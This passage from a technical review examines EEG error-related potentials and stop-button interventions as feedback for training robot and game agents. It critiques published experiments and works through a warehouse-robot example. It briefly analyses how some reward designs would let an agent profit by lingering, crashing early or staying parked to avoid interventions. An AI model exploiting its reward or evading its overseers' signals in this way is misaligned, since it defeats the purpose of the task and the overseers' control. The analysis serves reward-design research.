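Xu and colleagues report that the EEG feedback made training 2.25 times as fast and that the second method cut the number of moves people had to watch by about 76%. A decoder trained on one game also worked on another without retraining. That matters because there may not yet be a reliable way to label errors in a new task.

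The researchers also compared EEG with key presses. Online workers watched a maze agent that moved correctly 80% of the time, and marked each move as right or wrong. At one move every 1.5 s, they correctly labelled 74% of the good moves and 53% of the bad ones, even after the researchers excluded everyone who labelled fewer than half of the moves. At one move every 0.5 s, the figures fell to 56% and 22%. Key presses therefore work poorly at high speed, although paid online workers may have lost interest and done worse than supervised volunteers in a laboratory would have.

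The extra reward faded during training to limit the damage from wrong labels. Its weight was $3e^{-e/80}$ after $e$ games, falling from 3 at the start to 1.1 after 80 games and about 0.15 after 240. By then the agent was learning almost entirely from the game's own reward. Fading the reward is sensible if the person's reactions are only a shortcut to something the game already rewards. It would be a poor choice if the reactions contain information that the task reward lacks, such as a dislike of robots passing close to people, because that information would gradually be removed from the agent's reward.

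### Robot arms trained on replayed EEG

The two papers from 2025 tackled a harder problem. In July, Kim, Shin and Lee described training a simulated robot arm to pick up a red can and put it down at a marked spot, with a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread in the way. They used Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that stores every step in a memory and learns from each one many times. It suits continuous movement, where the agent doesn't choose from a short list of actions. However, wrong readings of the EEG also go into the memory, so the algorithm may learn from the same error repeatedly.

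The researchers compared three rewards. The sparse reward covered only success and collisions. The dense reward, written by hand, also measured how closely the arm followed an ideal path. The third combined the sparse reward with a weighted $1-p$ from the EEG. The researchers trained each policy for 150,000 steps and repeated the training with five random starting points for each of 12 people's EEG. The table gives the arm's success rate and its spread.

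| Steps of training | Sparse reward | Sparse reward plus EEG | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50,000 | 0.00 | 0.02 ± 0.12 | 0.06 ± 0.18 |
| 50,000–100,000 | 0.01 ± 0.05 | 0.17 ± 0.30 | 0.25 ± 0.41 |
| 100,000–150,000 | 0.00 | 0.39 ± 0.39 | 0.54 ± 0.45 |

Kim, Shin and Lee call the result comparable to that of the dense reward. The arm with EEG reached about 70% of the dense reward's success rate, far ahead of the sparse reward. But its path efficiency was 0.59, against 0.60 with the sparse reward and 0.74 with the dense reward. The researchers say this is because the aim was to follow people's unstated preferences, such as keeping clear of obstacles, and not to take the shortest path.

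The EEG, however, came from a public dataset that Ehrlich and Cheng recorded in an earlier experiment, in which 12 people watched a real robot that sometimes behaved unexpectedly, so nobody had expressed any preference about the simulated arm. While the arm trained, the software fed these stored recordings to the decoder as if someone were watching. For each person, the decoder was an EEGNet trained on the other people in the dataset, and for most of the 12 it classified between 70 and 90% of epochs correctly.

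What the arm could learn from this depends on which stored epoch the software used at each step. Kim, Shin and Lee describe a buffer that supplied "time-aligned epochs", but neither their paper nor Kim's master's thesis on the same experiment gives a rule connecting an epoch with what the arm had just done. In the November paper, the software streamed the epochs one after another, and nothing links them to the arm's behaviour.

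If the software simply played the epochs in order, the arm's good and bad moves were equally likely to coincide with an ErrP. For any state $s$ and action $a$, the average EEG reward would then be

$$E[\,1-p \mid s,a\,] = 1-\bar p$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability over the whole recording. This is the same for every action, so it contains no information about how to move the can. Any improvement would have to come from chance or from some side effect of random rewards on how the arm explored.

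If the software instead picked an error epoch whenever the arm made a mistake, the program must already have had a way to identify mistakes, most likely by comparing moves with the ideal path the researchers had defined. The EEG would then be a noisy copy of a hand-written reward. With a decoder that is equally accurate on both kinds of epoch, 70% accuracy gives $t-f = 0.4$ and 90% gives 0.8. The experiment would usefully show that the arm can learn from a dense reward despite that much decoding error, but the information about good and bad moves would still come from the program, not the people.

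The July results fit the second explanation better, because rewards unrelated to the arm's behaviour would be unlikely to raise its success rate from zero to 39%. The smaller gains in November, when the epochs came in sequence according to the paper, could be consistent with the first explanation. Publishing the matching rule would settle the question.

The researchers could also run a control in which they shuffle the epochs or replace the decoder's output with random numbers that have the same average and spread. If the arm learned just as well, the EEG would not have been responsible for the learning. Neither paper reports such a control. Santaniello and colleagues ran one with blood-oxygen signals and found that the benefit shrank as they corrupted the decoder's output.

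Kim, Shin and Lee note that robot arms also learned with the EEG of people whose decoders were barely better than chance, and take this as a sign that the method is robust. It could equally mean that learning didn't depend much on the EEG. They report that better decoders generally went with better results, which counts against this second explanation, but they show this only in a chart of 12 people.

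The researchers replayed recordings because training takes so long. If every step of the July experiment had used its own two-second epoch, a single training run would have needed 83 hours of EEG from one person. The 12 volunteers can't have provided that much, so the software must have reused the same epochs. A live version would need a way to use less EEG, perhaps by having people label a small number of runs, as Xu and colleagues did.

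### How large is the gain, and at what weight?

The November paper varied the weight of the EEG reward and trained for longer (250,000 steps). The arm again had to move an object past obstacles.

| Weight of EEG reward | Success rate | Path efficiency | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no EEG) | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 0.64 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 0.65 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 0.71 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
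| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 0.69 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 0.77 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 0.73 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

The best weight, 0.3, raised the success rate from 0.22 to 0.37. The spreads are so wide that this difference needs a lot of runs to support it. If the spreads are standard deviations between independent runs, the standard error of the difference with $n$ runs for each weight is

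$$\sqrt{\frac{0.38^2+0.45^2}{n}} = \frac{0.59}{\sqrt n}$$

The gain of 0.15 reaches two standard errors only if $n$ is at least about 62. With five runs, it would be little more than half a standard error. The paper describes 60 runs at the weight of 0.3, five for each of the 12 people, but doesn't specify how many runs each row of the comparison is based on. The 0.37 is also the highest of five results, and the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate the true value.

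The paper reports fewer collisions at low and moderate weights, but its figures don't support this. Collisions were higher than without EEG at weights of 0.1 and 0.2, and only slightly lower at 0.3. The spread in collisions is several times the average, so a few attempts with many collisions probably account for most of the total. At a weight of 0.5, the arm had the fewest collisions and the lowest success rate, which the paper attributes to excessive caution. McDuff and Kapoor's simulated car behaved similarly when its reward depended heavily on the predicted pulse.

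The best weight also differed between the two papers. In July, Kim, Shin and Lee tried 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and 0.7 gave the best results. In November, weights above 0.3 gave worse results. Kim, Shin and Lee suggested in July starting with a low weight and raising it as the arm learned. Xu and colleagues instead started with a high weight and faded the reward out.

Another difference is that the arm with the sparse reward never learned in July but succeeded 22% of the time in November. If the tasks were equally hard, the longer training probably explains the improvement, and some of the large gap in July would have come from stopping before the comparison arm had started to learn. The EEG reward would then have sped up learning, as the November paper claims, but not enabled anything the arm couldn't have learned without it.

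### Rewards that make an agent linger

The July reward, $1-p$, is positive at every step unless the decoder is certain of an error, when it is zero. An agent can therefore collect more reward by taking longer, which is a problem if finishing the task ends the run.

Suppose the warehouse robot gets 10 points for a delivery, after which the trip is over. It also gets a reward at every step that depends on whether the decoder produced a mark, with the rates of 0.70 and 0.132 from before. Compare a direct trip of 30 steps with a slow one of 60, neither of which contains an error:

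| Reward per step | Average for a correct step | Direct trip | Slow trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1-z$ | 0.868 | 36.0 | 62.1 |
| $0.5-z$ | 0.368 | 21.0 | 32.1 |
| $-z$ | −0.132 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| $-(z-f)/(t-f)$ | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the reward is $1-z$, the robot earns the most by putting off the delivery for as long as the overseer isn't alarmed. Discounting future rewards reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before, wandering around forever is worth $0.868/0.01 = 86.8$ points, so the robot would deliver the carton only if the delivery earned more than that.

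Centring the reward at 0.5, as in November, reduces the incentive to linger but doesn't eliminate it, since most steps are correct and most correct steps get no mark. With a pure penalty, $-z$, false marks make the expected reward slightly negative even for correct steps, so the robot hurries. If it is unlikely to succeed and a crash ends the run, it may do best by crashing early. Only the corrected reward in the last row is neutral, and only where $t$ and $f$ are right. The robot will hurry where false marks are more common than the engineer assumed and linger where they are less common.

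The extra reward that Xu and colleagues used avoids this by construction. Write $V(s)$ for the highest value of $Q$ in state $s$. Adding up the discounted extra rewards over a game of $T$ moves gives

$$\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\gamma^i\big[Q(s_i,a_i)-V(s_i)\big] + V(s_0) - \gamma^T V(s_T)$$

Each bracket is zero when the agent makes the move the person would have rated highest, and negative otherwise. The remaining two terms depend only on where the game starts and ends and on how long it takes, and the last one is zero if the final state has zero value. An agent that wanders in circles therefore gains nothing from the extra moves.

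Lingering can't explain the July results, because every run lasted exactly 1,000 steps, so adding a constant to each step's reward raises every policy's total by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. For the same reason, the switch from $1-p$ to $0.5-p$ wouldn't explain why the best weight fell from 0.7 to 0.3, provided that the November runs also had a fixed length. Longer training, changes in the task, or chance are more likely explanations. A warehouse trip has no fixed length, however, so a delivery robot trained on the July reward would be rewarded for taking longer.

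## What can a dated reaction of unknown cause add to a log of interventions?

A dated reaction can help an engineer find the mistake behind a late intervention, remove examples that the log wrongly counts as approved, and decide when to ask the overseer a question. The reaction doesn't contain the hidden cue, so a robot trained only on reactions still couldn't tell a closed aisle from an open one. The detection rates below come from an experiment, but the gains are calculated from those rates, and nobody has yet checked them in a warehouse.

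### Why the mark inherits the problem

The robot's turn and the radio message together cause the overseer's reaction at aisle 6. She and the robot's sensors both register the turn, but only she hears the message, and without it the turn wouldn't alarm her. Once alarmed, she may press the stop button, or she may wait and find that the robot corrects itself. The decoder may produce a mark in either case. The robot's data contains the turn and any mark or press, but not the message that explains her alarm.

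Statisticians call the message an unobserved confounder, a factor that is missing from the data but influences several things in it. Many methods for learning from interventions assume there are no such factors. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), for example, models the decision to intervene as a yes-or-no choice whose probability depends only on the robot's current observation. At aisle 6, the same observation leads to a press on one trip and not on the next.

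Work on imitation learning describes two ways this can go wrong. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes one, in which the learner is given too much information. Its example is a car trained on images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The car learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the training data almost perfectly but fails on the road. The paper also cites a driving experiment in which giving a network the car's past positions improved its predictions of the expert's actions, but cut the distance it covered by about half and more than doubled the number of interventions it needed.

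A reaction record could cause the same mistake. If an engineer trains the robot to predict presses of the stop button from everything in the record, the robot may learn to stop whenever a reaction mark appears, which would no longer work once the overseer takes off the EEG cap.

De Haan and colleagues look for the real causes of the expert's actions by training one network to act on any subset of the observed variables, then asking the expert about the situations where the network's actions differ most from subset to subset. This can't solve the aisle problem, because the radio message isn't among the observed variables.

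The closer parallel is a learner that can't see everything the expert responds to. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a drone that films traffic from above but can't see the tail lights drivers respond to in the car ahead. The paper provides a test, based on a diagram of what causes what, for whether a learner could match the expert from such data.

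Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, applied this approach to longer tasks, such as an ant-like robot walking through a maze. The expert observed which way the ant's body was facing, but for direction the learner had only a compass that a hidden wind also disturbed. Methods that ignored the hidden causes almost never succeeded. The new methods used the diagram to leave out the compass and reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average, because the ant's position and joint angles still carried enough information to navigate. Leaving out misleading features might stop the warehouse robot from avoiding aisle 6 every afternoon, but the robot couldn't detect a closure from the features that remained.

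### The aisle in numbers

Suppose aisle 6 is closed on 20% of trips, the robot always enters it, and the overseer reacts every time the robot enters a closed aisle. For each entry, the decoder has a true positive rate $t$ of 0.70 and a false positive rate $f$ of 0.132, the rates that Lopes-Dias and colleagues measured per trial in 2019.

| | Aisle closed | Aisle open | All entries |
|---|---|---|---|
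| Entries | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| With a mark | 140 | 106 | 246 |
| Without a mark | 60 | 694 | 754 |

Marks follow about 25% of the entries, and 57% of those marks are true. The robot can't separate the first two columns, so if it treats marks as penalties, it learns a single average for turning into aisle 6:

$$E[z \mid \text{turn}] = 0.2 \times 0.70 + 0.8 \times 0.132 = 0.246$$

Correcting for the decoder's errors gives 0.20, the true share of bad entries. Like the weight fitted to her reactions earlier, this average does not separate open trips from closed ones. If the robot loses 10 points for entering a closed aisle and 3 for a detour, it loses 2 points on average by entering, so it keeps entering. A robot that also received the radio message would detour only when the aisle was closed and lose 0.6 points per trip on average.

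The same mark is more useful as evidence about the aisle than as a grade for the turn. After a mark, the chance that the aisle is closed rises from 20% to 57%. After an entry without a mark, it falls to 8%. If the closure lasts until the next trip, the robot should detour after a mark and enter otherwise, which would cut the average penalty on that trip from 2 points to about 1.3.

This resembles an idea in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), which has the learner use the history of a run to infer what the expert can see. The approach applies to factors that are hidden from the learner but observed by the expert. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates these from factors hidden from the expert too, which act as noise in both the situation and the expert's actions. The overseer receives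 the radio message, so her reactions can carry information about it. But before the robot can interpret a mark this way, an engineer has to tell it that aisles can close and roughly how long closures last.

### Moving the blame back from the press

If an overseer presses the stop button four seconds after a bad turn, a method that labels the action just before the press as the mistake will label the wrong action. A dated reaction could show where to put the label instead.

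Imagine that the software searches the ten seconds before each press, because it has no information about how long she waited. That is five two-second stretches, one of which contains her reaction. If the decoder's rates hold in each stretch and its errors are independent, the results are:

| Marks in the ten seconds before the press | Share of presses |
|---|---|
| Only the real reaction | 40% |
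| The real reaction and at least one false mark | 30% |
| Only false marks | 13% |
| None | 17% |

If the software moved the label only when it found exactly one mark, it would move about half of the labels and put 79% of those in the right stretch, compared with 20% for a random choice among the five. The real accuracy would probably be lower, since the brain activity that prepares the press could trigger a mark.

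The gap between mark and press might also help Zhu and colleagues' method for late interventions, which trains a cost function by comparing pairs of short segments of driving or movement. A segment that ends in an intervention counts as worse than one that doesn't, provided the expert was at least as tolerant during the first. The method therefore relies on the expert to report their tolerance for each intervention. A mark four seconds before the press suggests high tolerance, and a mark half a second before it suggests low tolerance. Zhu and colleagues recorded no EEG, so it is still unknown whether the measured gap could replace the expert's report.

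Some interventions aren't caused by a single mistake. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. Progress had stalled when people intervened, but the robot's latest action was about as good, relative to the best available one, as when they didn't. The researchers measured progress as the rise over the last $k$ steps in $V$, an estimate of how promising the robot's situation is. If the rise is smaller than a threshold $\delta$, their simulated person intervenes with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise with probability $\beta$. Simulated people who followed this rule ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real people did. This is encouraging, though the researchers had tuned $k$ and $\delta$ on data from real people.

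If an overseer stops a robot because it has been dithering at a junction, a mark shows at best when she lost patience. Moving the whole label to the robot's command at that moment would be as arbitrary as leaving it at the moment she pressed stop. The engineer would do better to spread the label over the period of dithering.

Even a perfectly placed label leaves the aisle problem unsolved, because it blames the turn without showing which turns deserve the blame.

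### Reactions without a press

The absence of a press is ambiguous, and marks of the overseer's reactions could make it less so. Suppose the robot makes 100 entries into aisle 6, and the aisle is closed on 20 of them. The overseer reacts all 20 times but presses stop only 12 times, because the robot turns back by itself the other eight times. A method that treats the lack of a press as approval would count 88 entries as approved, including eight (9%) that alarmed her.

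Among these 88 entries, the decoder would produce about 5.6 true marks and 10.6 false ones, so treating every mark as disapproval would add almost twice as many wrong labels as right ones. Dropping the marked entries from the approved set without calling them bad would be safer. That would leave about 72 approved entries, only 2.4 of them (3%) wrongly approved, but would lose about 13% of the good examples. Zhu and colleagues' comparisons could benefit directly, because they depend on segments without an intervention being better than those with one.

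One objection is that the overseer may have had a good reason not to press. She might be alarmed by the turn and then remember that the aisle reopened at noon. The mark would record her first impression, which she had corrected by the time she decided not to press. Counting it as disapproval would teach the robot her mistake, but dropping the entry would lose an example that she approved of. The right treatment depends on how often people's alarms are justified, which engineers could measure by replaying marked moments on video and asking the overseers.

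### When a mark should prompt a question

If a mark appears and the robot's data contains nothing unusual just before it, such as a slipping carton or a person stepping into its path, the overseer may have reacted to something the robot can't observe. The robot could flag the moment and ask her. The strength of this evidence is the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{t}{f} = \frac{0.70}{0.132} \approx 5.3$$

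which multiplies the odds that a hidden cue was present. If it was present on 20% of entries, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to about 1.3 to 1, which is the 57% calculated above. For rarer cues, the same ratio gives much weaker results:

| Entries with a hidden cue | True flags per 1,000 entries | False flags per 1,000 entries | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 | 106 | 57% |
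| 5% | 35 | 125 | 22% |
| 1% | 7 | 131 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 132 | 0.5% |

The cue must be present on more than about 16% of entries for most flags to be true. A closure that common would probably already be on the robot's map.

Discarding marks that have a visible cause doesn't raise these shares, and it can lower them. A false mark usually has nothing unusual before it, so it stays in the log, while a genuine reaction to a slipping carton is discarded. In the hour of continuous scanning estimated earlier, with 12 errors and 236 false marks, suppose ten of the errors had a visible cause. About 1.4 genuine marks would then remain among nearly all of the false ones. Restricting the flags to specific events, such as entries into an aisle, is therefore essential.

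Repeated marks in the same place are stronger evidence. For a closure present on 1% of entries, one mark would raise the probability to 5%, a second on the next trip to 22%, and a third to 60%. Reaching 60% requires the robot to drive into a closed aisle three times, and the calculation assumes that the decoder's errors are independent. If a bright door beside aisle 6 makes the overseer blink and squint on every trip, the errors are not independent, and false marks will recur there.

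A flag that is usually false can still be worth acting on if asking the overseer about it takes little time. If a question takes five seconds and a confirmed closure saves two minutes, asking saves time overall when more than about 4% of the flags are true. For a cue on 1% of entries, about 5% would be true, so asking would be only just worthwhile. The overseer would also have to answer about 138 questions for every seven closures, and she might well start to dismiss the questions without thinking.

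The question has to be open-ended because the robot can only list options it can already represent. It can't offer "aisle 6 closed" if nobody has told it that aisles close. The answer is much more useful than the mark. Once the overseer explains that the aisle is closed from two until four, an engineer can add closures to the robot's data and relabel every entry from those two hours, including the ones the decoder missed, which removes the confounding.

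### Presses without marks, and trips without either

Some interventions involve no surprise, so they may produce no recorded reaction. *MILE* (2025) models a person who decides whether to take over by predicting whether the robot will fail, before seeing what it does. An overseer who has heard the radio message might do the same and stop the robot while it is still in the corridor. Error potentials to foreseen mistakes are probably weak, so the log would contain a press with no matching reaction.

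A press without a mark suggests that the overseer planned it. If the decoder has the rates used above, it produces no mark in 86.8% of the stretches without a reaction and in 30% of those with one. A missing mark is therefore about 2.9 times as likely if the overseer planned the press as if the robot surprised her. If half of all presses are planned, 74% of those without a mark would be planned, and the robot could ask her what she knew in advance. This estimate assumes that a planned press produces no detectable reaction, which experiments with supervisors would need to confirm.

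Lapses of attention are harder to recover. If boredom or a heavy workload keeps the overseer from noticing that the robot has entered a closed aisle, there is neither a mark nor a press. The trip then looks the same in the data as one on which the aisle was open and she was content. The intervention log and the reaction record both depend on her attention, so the second isn't an independent check on the first.

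### Adding a signal that carries content

A dated reaction shows roughly when something went wrong, and a correction can show what to do instead. In *Feasibility of detecting potential emergencies in symbiotic human-robot collaboration*, Buerkle, Bamber and colleagues (2021) tested whether EEG could detect when something goes wrong, for use in an emergency stop that would leave workers' hands free. They recorded 21 people during ten assembly tasks in which a robot could drop the workpiece, crush it on the table or appear to malfunction. Their classifier detected these events with high accuracy by counting peaks in the EEG after a wavelet transform, which separates a signal into rhythms at each moment.

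The brain responses to the three kinds of emergency were very similar. This suits an emergency stop, because the robot should halt in all three cases, but a learning robot could not use the responses to tell the emergencies apart. The analysis was offline, so the classifier didn't stop a robot during the experiment. As Achanccaray and colleagues point out, the participants had no experience with such robots and might respond differently from people who operate them every day. Buerkle and colleagues propose the method as an addition to existing safety systems.

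Even a perfect emergency stop gives limited guidance, because it shows that a behaviour shouldn't continue but not what should replace it (*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, 2026). Many policies avoid interventions equally well. The simplest way for the warehouse robot to avoid every stop and every mark caused by its behaviour is to stay parked. So a robot also needs the task's own goals to choose among these policies.

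DelPreto and colleagues' drilling system, which Achanccaray and colleagues include in their review, uses an EEG signal to detect an error and a hand gesture to correct it. Seven people sat behind a robot arm that carried a drill towards one of three targets on a mock aircraft fuselage. A light served the same purpose as the radio message by showing the person which target was correct. The robot chose its target at random, with a 70% chance of being right.

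A decoder looked for an error potential in the EEG from 0.2 to 0.8 s after the robot's arm began to move. If it found one, the robot stopped and the person flicked their right wrist left or right to select another target. Muscle sensors on the right forearm detected the flick. The person could also stop the robot with a gesture at any time. The robot ended at the correct target in 97.3% of trials, up from 69.5% before correction.

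The gestures probably account for most of that gain. The EEG decoder was right only about 54% of the time across all seven participants, and it was trained on recordings from the two whom the review mentions. The gesture detector found 66% of left flicks and 85% of right ones, with only 17 false detections in more than five hours. Trials took 8.2 s longer than undisturbed ones when the EEG flagged an error and the person then corrected it, and 5.6 s longer when the person interrupted by gesture alone. DelPreto and colleagues didn't run the robot with gestures only, so their results don't show whether the EEG improved the final accuracy.

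In Teegavarapu and colleagues' recordings, people's corrective actions were often worse than those of the fully trained robot in the same situations, partly because a task can have several good solutions and the person may prefer a different one from the robot. Their method therefore gives the robot a bonus for the steps a person controlled, but doesn't spread it to earlier steps, since that would reward the behaviour that made the person step in.

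DelPreto and colleagues' robot also learned nothing from the corrections, because it chose its target at random on every trial. If the warehouse overseer used the same system, a flick of the wrist could send the robot to aisle 7, but the robot wouldn't learn that aisle 6 is closed until four and could go there again on the next trip.
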